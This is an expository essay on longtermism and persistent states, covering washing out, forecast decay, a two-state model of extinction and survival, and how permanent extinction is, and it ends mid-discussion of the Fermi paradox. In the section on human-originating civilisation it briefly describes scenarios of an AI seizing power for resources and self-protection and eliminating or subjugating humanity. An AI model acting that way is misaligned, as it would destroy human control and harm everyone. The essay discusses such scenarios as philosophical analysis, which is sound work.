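# Extinction and survival as persistent states: when the effects of reducing extinction risk last into the far future

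## Why the effects of most actions fade from the expected value of the far future

The argument from persistent states, in moral philosophy, concerns how much present actions can matter to the distant future. Its defenders accept that the consequences of most actions become impossible to foresee as time passes. But they argue that human extinction and human survival are persistent states, meaning that once the world enters one, it tends to stay there for an extremely long time. They conclude that an action that slightly shifts the odds between the two may keep its value for as long as the states last. The argument is part of the debate about longtermism, a family of views that give the far future great weight in present decisions.

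Both sides of that debate mostly reason in terms of expected value. To find an action's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A flood barrier with a 10 per cent chance of saving 200 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 20 lives, even though it will save either 200 people or none. The figure reflects what someone knows when choosing, so it can change as they learn more.

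The border between the near and far future is a matter of convention. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, suggest about 100 years after the decision. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, puts it at 1,000 years.

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important present decisions. Greaves and MacAskill defend a more exact version, in which every option that is near-best overall in such a decision is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The argument starts from the number of people who could live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts another million years, with ten billion lives in each century, 10<sup>14</sup> lives are still to come, and only one in ten thousand of them are lived in this century.

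The size of that future is irrelevant to a decision, however, if nobody can tell which present actions would make it better. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the difference in expected value between two options at each future moment shrinks with time, fast enough that near-term effects tend to contribute most of the total difference. They accept the hypothesis for some decisions but reject it for the question of how a society should spend its money. The speed of the shrinking matters because, over a million years, a difference that fades slowly enough could still add up to more than everything an action does in its first century.

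The worry is much older than longtermism. Tarsney finds it in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), which says that we think we have acted rationally if we have secured a balance of good "within a few years or months or days".

### Expected effects and actual effects

The hypothesis is about an action's effects ex ante, that is, as judged at the moment of choice from the information then available. The situation is very different ex post, when we count everything the action actually causes, foreseen or not.

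A person who goes shopping might delay a stranger by half a minute. The stranger gets home slightly later, and a couple conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. That child alters the timing of thousands of other lives. A few centuries later, the population may consist of entirely different people, and it could include a tyrant or a great scientist who would not have existed without the shopping trip. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that washing out is false as a claim about actual effects. It is much more plausible as a claim about expected effects, because the shopper has no reason to think a tyrant is more likely if he goes than if he stays at home. The unforeseeable consequences cancel when he compares his options, so he can decide based on the foreseeable ones.

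Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, is less willing to grant that actual effects are so large. An action that changes who lives in the future may still leave the future with about as much good as it would otherwise have contained. This disagreement makes little difference in practice, because people choosing today can only use the ex ante assessment, and both sides argue about longtermism in those terms.

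A critic of longtermism has two lines of attack, which Tarsney calls the control challenge and the epistemic challenge. The control challenge is that even perfectly informed people could do nothing now that would substantially improve the far future. The epistemic challenge is that such actions may well exist, but we cannot tell them apart from actions that would do nothing or make things worse.

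### Effects that shrink and effects that cancel

Thorstad draws a related distinction between two reasons why the expected long-term effect of an action may be small.

One reason is that large long-term effects may simply be very improbable. Suppose someone writes down every size of long-term impact an action might have and puts a probability on each. Larger impacts will usually be less likely. If the probabilities fall more slowly than the sizes grow, the rare enormous impacts dominate the expected value. If the probabilities fall much faster, those impacts contribute almost nothing, and Thorstad calls this rapid diminution. He illustrates it with a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation equals the value of ten lives saved. The chance of an impact worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million. Astronomical impacts remain possible, but too improbable to matter.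 (He does not hold that a bell curve is always the right model, and with a fatter-tailed curve the result could be quite different.)

Thorstad draws his evidence from persistence studies, in which researchers look for historical events whose effects still show long afterwards. Often they find no such effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most and least heavily bombed areas showed no statistically significant difference in population size or poverty rates. Some studies do link low social trust in parts of Africa to the slave trade, and unequal gender roles to the introduction of the plough. Thorstad considers such findings few and disputed, and adds that most of these events had short-term effects of comparable importance.

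The null results also call for some caution, because a comparison between areas of one country cannot detect an effect that the whole country shares. As Thorstad notes, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki ended a major war. The studies do support the claim that a large shock can disappear from local statistics within decades, even when one would have expected its effects to last for generations.

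The other reason is that possible good and bad effects can cancel out in expectation. A driver might crash into the woman who would have founded a world government, or into her chief opponent. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of doing a million units of good in the far future and a 1 per cent chance of doing a million units of harm. Its expected effect is zero, even though its actual effect could be enormous. If the chance of good rises to 1.1 per cent, the expected effect becomes 1,000 units. Most of the good still cancels, but what remains may exceed anything the action does in the near term. We can therefore ignore stakes of that size only if the cancellation is very nearly complete.

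Why expect it to be nearly complete? Thorstad answers with a model that he adapts from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before any forecast, the long-term value of an action follows a bell curve centred on zero, with variance $\sigma_U^2$. Then comes a forecast that puts the value at $s$, subject to a random error with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Someone who updates by the rules of probability should now expect a value of $D \times s$, where

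$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_\epsilon^2 / \sigma_U^2}$$

If the error variance equals the prior variance, $D$ is one half. If it is 99 times as large, $D$ is one hundredth, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved implies an expected value of only 10. When forecasts get worse with distance, $D$ works like a discount on later benefits, even though it doesn't assume that later people matter less. $D$ depends on the ratio between the two variances, so it stays constant if the possible gains and losses grow as fast as the error.

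Thorstad keeps the phrase "washing out" for cancellation alone. Greaves and MacAskill's hypothesis covers a shrinking expected difference whatever its cause.

### How fast prediction decays

Under this model, the washing-out hypothesis depends on how quickly forecasting error grows. The longest systematic record on political questions comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that specialists and educated generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, that particular borders would change.

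Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with a simple rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to how often changes actually occurred over the period. The rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

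| Horizon | Nuclear status, forecasters | Nuclear status, simple rule | Borders, forecasters | Borders, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasting errors grow with the time horizon for both nuclear status and borders, and faster for borders. This is partly because more borders change in 25 years than in 5, which makes the outcomes harder to predict, and the simple rule also does worse. Between 10 and 25 years, forecasters' lead over the rule halved on borders but shrank only slightly on nuclear status. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear status but no better on borders.

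Tetlock and colleagues also extended the curves, projecting that border forecasts become no better than chance just after 50 years, while the specialists' nuclear forecasts are still well above chance after 100. These projections rest on only three points per curve. The samples were small (13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997), the forecasters worked in a hurry, and the researchers had deliberately chosen slow-changing subjects to give them a reasonable chance of success. The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war over the next century, and those estimates can be checked in 2097.

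Other results are similarly uneven. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance on questions a little over a year from closing. The project's best forecasters did substantially better than chance at that distance, and Muehlhauser reports that they were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Tetlock has written that the accuracy of the experts in his original study "declined toward chance five years out", but Tarsney points out that it stayed significantly above chance.

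There is almost no record of how accurate forecasts are beyond a few decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old long-range forecasts to score and found most of them unusable. A 1964 forecast, for example, predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple alternative method to compare their forecasts with. Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Claims about predictability over thousands of years, whether optimistic or pessimistic, therefore extrapolate from at most a few decades of evidence.

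There is some theoretical reason to doubt that we can predictably influence the far future. In many complex systems, tiny differences in the starting point lead to quite different outcomes, which is why detailed weather forecasts fail within weeks. If any measurement error in a system doubles every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten weeks, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Tarsney observes that if human history behaves like this in the respects that determine how our actions turn out, our inability to measure the present exactly may prevent us from steering the far future.

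Sensitivity to initial conditions prevents long-range prediction of some features of a system but not others, so each feature has to be considered separately. It makes next month's weather unpredictable, for example, but anyone can predict that January in Norway will be colder than July. Tetlock and colleagues describe a moderate school of thought which holds that stabilising feedback creates "pockets of predictability" in politics as well.

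### What a fading effect adds up to

Suppose a town cleans up its air, and its residents gain 100 extra years of healthy life in the first year. The expected benefit then shrinks because the town changes, other measures would eventually have cleaned the air anyway, and it becomes harder to tell whether the knock-on effects are good or bad. If we assume for illustration that the expected benefit halves every 50 years, then after $t$ years it is $100 \times (1/2)^{t/50}$ healthy years per year.

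The first 50 years bring about 3,600 healthy years. The next 50 bring half of that, the 50 after them half again, and so on for ever:

$$3{,}600 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 7{,}200$$

Three quarters of the total comes in the first century. Everything after the first thousand years adds up to about two and a half days of healthy life, so it makes practically no difference whether humanity survives for ten thousand years or a billion. Strong longtermism can therefore fail even if the future is as large as its defenders believe.

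The policy's total value depends on how quickly its effects decay. If their half-life were 5,000 years instead of 50, the same policy would be worth about 720,000 healthy years, nearly 99 per cent of them after the first century. With no decay at all, it would produce 100 million healthy years over a million years.

Even bombed cities quickly returned to their former size, so it is hard to believe that the effects of ordinary policies have a long half-life. But this evidence is about ordinary actions on average, and there may be exceptions. Even Thorstad allows that the survey of dangerous asteroids that the United States Congress funded in the 1990s may largely avoid both diminution and cancellation. Its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe that might end human history. This leaves open which effects, if any, escape the decay, and what would have to be true of the world for them to do so.

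## What a persistent state is and how it preserves a difference

Greaves and MacAskill offer a general method for finding actions whose expected effects do not fade quickly, and they apply it mainly to extinction. They consider the set of all conditions the world could be in at a single moment, down to the position of the last atom, and treat the history of the universe as a path through this set. A persistent state is a region of the set in which the world, if it is there, has an extremely long expected stay. "Expected" here means an average weighted by probability.

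The world can change a great deal while staying in such a region. It has stayed in the region where human beings exist through ice ages, plagues and the invention of farming. The region where the Roman Empire exists is much smaller, and the world left it long ago.

The recipe has four conditions:

1. There are at least two persistent states, and they differ significantly in value.
2. The world is not yet in any of them.
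3. It might settle into one of them in the foreseeable future.
4. Something we can do now changes the probability that it ends up in a better one rather than a worse one.

If all four conditions hold, the action's expected effect lasts because the states last. Greaves and MacAskill say that whether the real world contains states like these is an empirical question. They think it does, and their first example is the pair of humanity's existence and its non-existence.

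Lasting effects that fail the first condition are easy to find. In the 2019 version of his paper, Tarsney points out that anyone who shines a laser pointer at the sky can be fairly sure of making a difference a billion years from now, since some photons will be crossing a region of distant space that they would otherwise have missed, but this leaves nobody better or worse off. Predictions that fail the fourth condition are also easy to find. Tarsney is confident that the observable universe will still contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but none of us can change that.

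The third condition is about timing. If the world settled into one state or another only after a million years, an action today could influence which one only if its effects did not wash out before then.

### Attractors, absorbing states and states that are slow to leave

Greaves and MacAskill called these regions "attractor states" in a 2019 draft of the same paper, but had switched to "persistent states" by 2021. The newer name is better because "attractor" already has a different meaning in the study of dynamical systems, where it is a set of conditions that a system moves towards from nearby. For example, the bottom of a bowl is an attractor because a marble released anywhere on the side rolls down to it.

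Both versions of the definition concern only how long the world stays in a state once it is there, and neither requires such a pull. A state can have either property without the other. A marble in a shallow bowl on a shaking table keeps rolling to the bottom, but it also keeps jumping out again. A book lying on a flat floor may stay in the same place for years, but another book a metre away will not slide towards it.

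An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. It is the limiting case of a persistent state, in which the probability of leaving is zero. If someone burns the only copy of a manuscript, for example, the text is lost for good. Again, the state doesn't have to attract the system, and an intact manuscript on a shelf has no tendency to end up in a fire.

Most persistent states can end, but they usually last a long time. If the world has a constant one-in-a-million chance of leaving a state each year, it will stay there for a million years on average, though it could leave in the first year.

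Extinction is at least close to an absorbing state, since humanity would be extremely unlikely to evolve again. Survival is at best a state that humanity is slow to leave. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that non-extinction is an attractor only "to a lesser extent". In the 2021 version of their paper, they concede that there are significant risks of premature extinction, and base the claim that survival is persistent on how long they expect humanity to last on average.

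They changed the wording of the definition along with the name. Under the 2019 definition, a world that enters an attractor state "tends to remain" there for an extremely long time, whereas the 2021 definition requires the expected stay to be extremely long. The two definitions are not equivalent. A civilisation with a 99 per cent chance of dying out within a thousand years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years doesn't tend to last, but its expected lifespan is about ten million years, so its survival counts as persistent under the 2021 definition.

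This makes it easier to accept that survival is a persistent state, since even someone who thinks humanity will probably be gone quite soon can accept it. But nearly all of the expected time in that state may then come from an unlikely outcome, and so may the value of any action that relies on the state's persistence.

### How a difference in probability decays

With a simple two-state model, we can calculate exactly how long an action's effect lasts when the states last a long time but not forever.

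Suppose the world is about to go through a dangerous period that ends at year 0. At year 0 the world is in one of two states, survival or extinction. Let $a$, the hazard rate, be the probability per year that a surviving civilisation is destroyed. Let $b$ be the probability per year that a world without a civilisation gains a new one of similar value. Suppose also that an action taken before year 0 raises the probability of survival at year 0 by $p$.

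Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses the example of an intervention that raises the chance of getting through the near term from 80 to 81 per cent. If there were 1,000 copies of the world with the intervention and 1,000 without it, 810 worlds in the first group and 800 in the second would have survived at year 0, a gap of 10 worlds.

In the following year, $810a$ worlds in the first group go extinct, compared to $800a$ in the second. The first group loses more because it has more surviving worlds, so the gap shrinks by $10a$. In the same year, $190b$ extinct worlds recover in the first group, compared to $200b$ in the second. The second group regains more because it has more extinct worlds, so the gap shrinks by another $10b$. In total, the gap of 10 shrinks by $10(a+b)$.

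The same thing happens every year. Whatever the size of the gap, it loses a fraction $a + b$ of itself. If we write $D(t)$ for the difference in the probability of survival after $t$ years, and treat time as continuous, then

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -(a+b)\,D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D(t) = p\,e^{-(a+b)t}$$

This is exponential decay, the same pattern as the fading benefits of cleaner air in a town, though possibly far slower. Adding up the difference over all future years gives the expected number of extra years that the world spends in the better state:

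$$\int_0^\infty p\,e^{-(a+b)t}\,dt = \frac{p}{a+b}$$

The result depends only on the difference between the original 80 and 81 per cent. The expected value is the expected years multiplied by how much better a year of survival is than a year of extinction, assuming that this amount is the same every year.

Tarsney uses the same exponential factor in his models of the far future, with a single rate covering both events that destroy a civilisation and events that create one.

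### Both states have to last

Take an action that raises the probability of survival by one percentage point, so $p = 0.01$. Suppose that $b$ is $10^{-7}$ per year, which means that a world without a civilisation would need ten million years on average to produce another. The table gives the results for several values of $a$. (All these rates are for illustration.)

| Hazard rate of survival, $a$ (per year) | Time for the difference to halve | Expected extra years of survival | The same, if extinction is exactly permanent ($b = 0$) |
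|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 6,900 years | 99.9 | 100 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 630,000 years | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 6.3 million years | 91,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 6.9 million years | 100,000 | no limit |

In the first row, a civilisation that gets through the dangerous period lasts 10,000 years on average. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then adds about 100 expected years, because it has a 1 per cent chance of making a difference that lasts about 10,000 years. In the second row, the average lifespan is a million years, and the same reduction adds about 9,100 expected years.

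The last column shows that it can matter little whether extinction is permanent. If $a$ is $10^{-4}$, making extinction irreversible instead of very long adds about five weeks to the 99.9 years. The difference still decays at rate $a$, because the worlds that the action saved later go extinct for other reasons and are then no better off than the worlds it failed to save.

Similarly, death is permanent, but a doctor who saves a patient from a heart attack adds only the years the patient goes on to live.

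The permanence of extinction starts to matter once survival is very stable. In the third row, a civilisation lasts 100 million years on average, but after extinction a new one would appear in about ten million years. This cuts the action's value to less than a tenth of what it would be if extinction were irreversible. Even if survival were perfectly secure, as in the last row, the action would be worth no more than 100,000 years.

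In general, the less stable of the two states limits how long the difference lasts. The average lifetime of the difference is $1/(a+b)$, which is always between half the shorter average stay and the full length of that stay.

Many ordinary improvements last a long time but make only a temporary difference, because the alternative to them would not have lasted. Ord's example is a scientific discovery. Once researchers have made it, people may know it for as long as there are people, so $a$ is close to zero. But someone else would usually have made it later. If the chance of that is 10 per cent per year, the difference lasts only ten years on average, however long the knowledge survives.

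Tarsney makes this an explicit requirement. He says a strategy for making a persistent difference depends on four factors. The target state must be better than its alternative (importance), we must be able to make it substantially more likely (tractability), and both the target state (persistence) and its alternative (complement persistence) must tend to last. Greaves and MacAskill's recipe includes the same requirement, since it needs at least two persistent states.

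The stability of survival is easier to overlook in other presentations. Ord gives three reasons why the effects of existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, don't wash out: they could happen in our own time, they would rule out any later recovery, and people could prevent them. None of these reasons involves the stability of survival. It becomes relevant only when he adds that the expected value of prevention is proportional to humanity's whole long-term potential, because that potential depends on how long humanity would otherwise last.

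The two-state model assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant, and that they are the same whether or not anyone takes the action. The second assumption is easy to doubt, since a civilisation saved only by a last-minute intervention may be more fragile than one that was never in much danger. If diplomats prevent a nuclear war but the weapons and the rivalry remain, the world they saved may face the same threat again within decades. The relevant value of $a$ is then the one for rescued worlds, which could be much higher than the average. But an action that also made the world safer in every later period would be worth more than $p/(a+b)$.

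### The world is already in one of the two states

Taken literally, Greaves and MacAskill's main example fails one of their conditions. Their recipe requires that the world has not yet entered any of the persistent states, but they count the existence of humanity as a persistent state, and humans already exist.

The problem arises because the region "human beings exist" is too broad. It includes both a secure civilisation with a million years ahead of it and the last minute before a fatal asteroid impact, so how long the world can expect to stay there depends on its position within the region. We can avoid this by using a smaller region, in which human-originating civilisation has survived the dangers of the near term. Human-originating civilisation means humanity and any biological or artificial successors that descend from it or that it creates. The world has not reached the smaller region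 yet, and extinction would prevent it from ever doing so.

Tarsney avoids the puzzle by asking whether the world is in the better state at a given date, instead of whether it enters that state. His $p$ is the difference an action makes to the probability that the world is in the better state 1,000 years from now, which for extinction is roughly the probability that humanity survives until then. It doesn't matter that the world is in that state today, because it may no longer be after the dangerous period.

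The requirement that the world has not settled yet still matters, because an action can only remove risk that exists. Suppose humanity were already secure, with a hazard rate of $10^{-6}$ per year. The total risk over the next century would be about 0.01 per cent, so no action could raise the chance of surviving that century by more than 0.01 percentage points. An action can achieve $p = 0.01$ only if the near-term risk is at least 1 per cent.

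So the figure of 9,100 years assumes that extinction risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. If the dangerous period is the next century, the risk must be at least 1 per cent now and then fall at least a hundredfold. The figure of 100 years doesn't need this hypothesis. A hazard rate of $10^{-4}$ per year amounts to about 1 per cent per century, so the risk could stay where it is, though the action would then have to eliminate practically all of this century's risk.

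### Strategies that need no persistent state

An effect can also last in ways the recipe doesn't describe, and the best known is speeding up progress. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill imagine that some new technology arrives early, so that the world reaches the level of progress in 2029 that it would otherwise have reached in 2030. Progress then continues as before, but a year ahead of schedule. The world passes through the same stages sooner, without entering any state it would otherwise have missed, and everyone who lives later is slightly better off for as long as conditions keep improving.

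Once conditions stop improving and both versions of history have reached the same plateau, being a year ahead no longer brings any benefit. Greaves and MacAskill expect the gains in well-being from economic growth to level off within a few thousand years. They conclude that the long-run benefits of advancing progress are fairly modest, unless future populations become much larger or people become capable of much better lives.

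The total also depends on how humanity's history ends. Suppose a year at today's level is worth 1 unit and the last year of history will be worth 10. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example because the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, then advancing progress by a year removes one year at today's level and adds one at the final level, for a net gain of 9 units. But progress might itself cause the end, perhaps through a weapon that someone eventually invents. In that case the end also comes a year earlier, so no extra year replaces the lost one and the total falls by 1 unit.

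In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. With these numbers, advancing progress is still good in expectation if the chance that the end date is fixed is more than 10 per cent. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress, but he doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely.

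In neither case does the result depend directly on how long humanity lasts. The gain is 9 units whether the future has ten thousand years or a billion, provided the first and last years are worth the same. The value of avoiding extinction, by contrast, grows with the length of the future. For a future of a million years, Ord estimates that advancing progress by a year is about as good as raising the chance of surviving the near term by one part in a million, and he thinks the second is much easier to achieve. (This assumes a fixed end date, and that an average future year is worth about as much as the gap between the final year and today.)

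A permanent increase in the rate of progress would be worth more if humanity's end date stayed fixed, because the lead would keep growing. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years left, the value of a year climbs steadily from 1 to 10 units over that time, and progress permanently becomes 1 per cent faster. Humanity then reaches its original final stage about 99 years early. With a fixed end date, this adds about 446 units, and the gain grows with the length of the future. If the end also comes earlier, total value falls by about 545 units.

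Ord doubts that many such increases are permanent. Agriculture probably sped up human progress a great deal, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so preventing one of those inventions would only have delayed the change. Scientific discoveries are similar, because a world that missed one would not have gone without it for long.

Tarsney describes another exception, which is more of a thought experiment. In it, the quality of a society's moral values can be measured on a scale, and in each period it moves one step up or one step down with equal probability, which is called an unbiased random walk. If reformers manage to start the society at +3 instead of +2, its expected position is one step higher at every later time, because the steps up and down cancel on average.

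Yet the society doesn't stay at +3, or even above +2. After 10,000 periods it will typically be around 100 steps from where it started, in either direction. Nobody looking at its history could detect the reformers' single step. So an expected difference can last forever even though no particular condition does.

The reformers' advantage lasts only if nothing pulls the society's values back. Suppose that in each generation they also return 1 per cent of the way towards some long-run average, perhaps because human nature or economic pressures favour certain values. The advantage then shrinks by 1 per cent per generation, so about 37 per cent of it is left after 100 generations and almost none after 1,000. The advantage would also fade if there were a best and a worst possible set of values, because the starting point of a random walk between fixed limits eventually stops affecting where the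 walk is likely to be. Tarsney sets both exceptions aside and concentrates on persistent differences, which he thinks cover most of the plausible strategies for improving the far future.

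## How permanent extinction is

Greaves and MacAskill treat the non-existence of humanity as the clearest example of a persistent state, because the chance of humanity evolving again is tiny. That is true of our species, but in the two-state model the persistence of extinction depends on $b$, the yearly chance that a new civilisation of similar value appears, and that civilisation need not be human. How permanent extinction is therefore depends on what has gone extinct: *Homo sapiens*, human-originating civilisation, intelligent life on Earth, or every civilisation in the part of the universe we could reach.

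### Homo sapiens

If every human died, the species would almost certainly never return. Biologists classify organisms by descent, so an animal that evolved from chimpanzees ten million years from now would belong to a different species, even if it looked and thought just like us.

If humans went extinct, even a species that only looked like us would be extremely unlikely to evolve. Humans arose through a long series of mutations, each of which had to occur and then spread through a particular population. Suppose that only 100 of them mattered, and that each had an independent one-in-ten chance of happening again. The chance of all 100 happening again would be one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

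Unrelated lineages often evolve the same useful feature, which biologists call convergent evolution. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 separate times. But sharing a feature doesn't make two lineages the same species. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that something like human intelligence may have been a probable outcome of Earth's history, but they don't claim that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

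A later civilisation might rebuild our species from preserved DNA, but in that case the world would already have a civilisation again.

### Human-originating civilisation

*Homo sapiens* could disappear without a catastrophe if our descendants slowly evolve into something else. Greaves and MacAskill therefore use "human" for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, including non-biological ones.

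This makes a takeover by artificial intelligence hard to classify. In the scenario Greaves and MacAskill describe, an AI far more capable than people seizes power to secure resources and protect itself, and it eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity. It may then settle other stars, since extra resources help with almost any goal, and it may create an enormous workforce almost entirely of AIs. If it has killed everyone, our species is extinct, but an AI that people made is still planning, building and expanding. Greaves and MacAskill therefore discuss AI takeover separately from extinction, as a choice between persistent states in which civilisation survives.

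Under their definition of "human", it matters whether these AIs have moral status. They may count as our descendants if they are conscious and their lives can go well or badly. If they have no experiences, the world may contain a lot of industry but nobody who benefits from it, and it could be worth no more than an empty planet. It is clearer to ask separately whether a civilisation exists and what its existence is worth. An AI takeover that kills everyone then ends *Homo sapiens* but leaves a human-originating civilisation whose value is unknown.

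Conversely, *Homo sapiens* could survive in a future that has lost nearly all its value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, includes a possible example, in which an AI takes all power from people but conserves the species, as people have done with giant pandas.

If people and their machines all disappeared, human-originating civilisation could not return, because any later civilisation would have a different origin. This permanence follows from the definition, so we learn little from it about how much would be lost. That depends on whether another civilisation would take our place.

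### Intelligent life on Earth

The Earth has plenty of time left to produce another intelligent species. Mills and colleagues cite models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years before heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide ends it. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six or seven million years ago, and a billion years is more than a hundred times as long.

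There are also many candidates. Crows use tools, wolves and dogs can follow another animal's gaze, and many species solve puzzle boxes. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm with very little intelligence, so the two groups must have become intelligent independently. Mills and colleagues conclude that the basic toolkit of intelligence existed before humans did, and that most differences between species are differences of degree.

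However, no other living species has built anything like a technological civilisation, and the last step, from intelligent animals to ones that develop advanced technology, may be the improbable one. In the best-known argument for this, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, while the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. He saw no reason why the time evolution needs to produce intelligent observers should be related to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were about equal.

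If evolution usually needed much less than 10 billion years to produce intelligent life, we should have appeared when the Earth was far younger. If it usually needs much more, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do tend to produce it fairly late, before their star dies. We did appear fairly late, and Carter concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

He explained its rarity by proposing that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing $n$ such steps within a time $T$ is roughly proportional to $T^n$. With five hard steps, doubling the available time makes success 32 times as likely, so success tends to come late.

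Popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. If a disease killed only humans, evolution would not have to repeat most of these steps, because bacteria, plants and animals would still exist. The chance of a successor would then depend on the last step, which is hard according to every proposal that Mills and colleagues surveyed. If those proposals are right, another species probably won't take that step in the next billion years. A catastrophe that also killed most animals would reduce the chance further.

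#### What our own existence can tell us

If the last step was a hard step, how long it took doesn't indicate how difficult it was. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the mathematical reason. On planets that complete every step in time, each hard step takes the same average share of the available time, however difficult it is.

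To see why, imagine many planets that each have a billion years to complete one last step. In one group the step would take 10 billion years on average, and in the other 1,000 billion. Most planets in both groups run out of time. The few that succeed take about half a billion years on average, whichever group they are in, so their inhabitants can't tell from how long the step took which group they belong to. But if they died out and evolution had another billion years, the chance of a second success would be about 10 per cent in the first group and 0.1 per cent in the second.

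Our existence is only weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because everyone who wonders how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observer selection effect. Tarsney makes the same point about our existence, which is the most important evidence on whether typical mammals are likely to give rise to something like us.

The evidence from octopuses and crows largely avoids this problem, since we could be here to ask the question even if they weren't clever. It supports the view that much of intelligence evolves readily. We can infer less from it about cumulative technology, because neither lineage has developed any.

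The absence of other technological species may not be strong evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our ancestors then "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If competition from us is holding other species back, our extinction would remove that obstacle.

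A feature can also seem unique because the other examples have vanished. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. They later found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing between 90 and 140 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out long ago, we would probably never have known about the second case.

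Mills and colleagues offer another explanation of Carter's coincidence. Early Earth was uninhabitable for humans and for some of the organisms that had to precede them, partly because the air had too little oxygen. We may have appeared late because suitable conditions arose late, even if each step was likely once conditions allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, suitable conditions exist now, and a successor might need only millions of years to evolve.

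Animal life has been abundant on Earth for about 540 million years and has produced one technological civilisation, which gives a very rough rate of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year. At that rate, the chance of another appearing within the next billion years is more than 80 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, because we could only have observed a history with at least one civilisation. It could also be higher, because more species today seem likely candidates to develop technology than 500 million years ago. It is therefore much less certain that human extinction would permanently end technological civilisation on Earth than that it would permanently end our species.

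### Any civilisation in the reachable universe

Tarsney's model uses an even broader idea of survival. The better state is one in which the accessible universe contains an intelligent civilisation, whoever built it. The accessible universe is everything we could reach from Earth by leaving today and travelling no faster than light. If we died out, a new civilisation from Earth or one from another star could take our place.

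Such a civilisation could reach the solar system from far away by sending ships or machines to neighbouring stars, building more there, and repeating the process. Most estimates of the time needed to settle a whole galaxy this way are around ten million years. If we had died out, the civilisation could then use the matter and energy that our descendants would otherwise have used.

#### The chance that nobody else is there

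Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, estimate how likely it is that we are alone. The usual method is the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by factors such as the fraction of habitable planets where life begins and the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. People often use a single best guess for each term. Because there are so many stars, the result tends to imply a galaxy full of civilisations, which makes it seem paradoxical that we have detected none.

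Their toy example shows how using single estimates for uncertain factors can hide the chance of an empty galaxy. Suppose the probability that a civilisation arises at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then practically zero. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty more than 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

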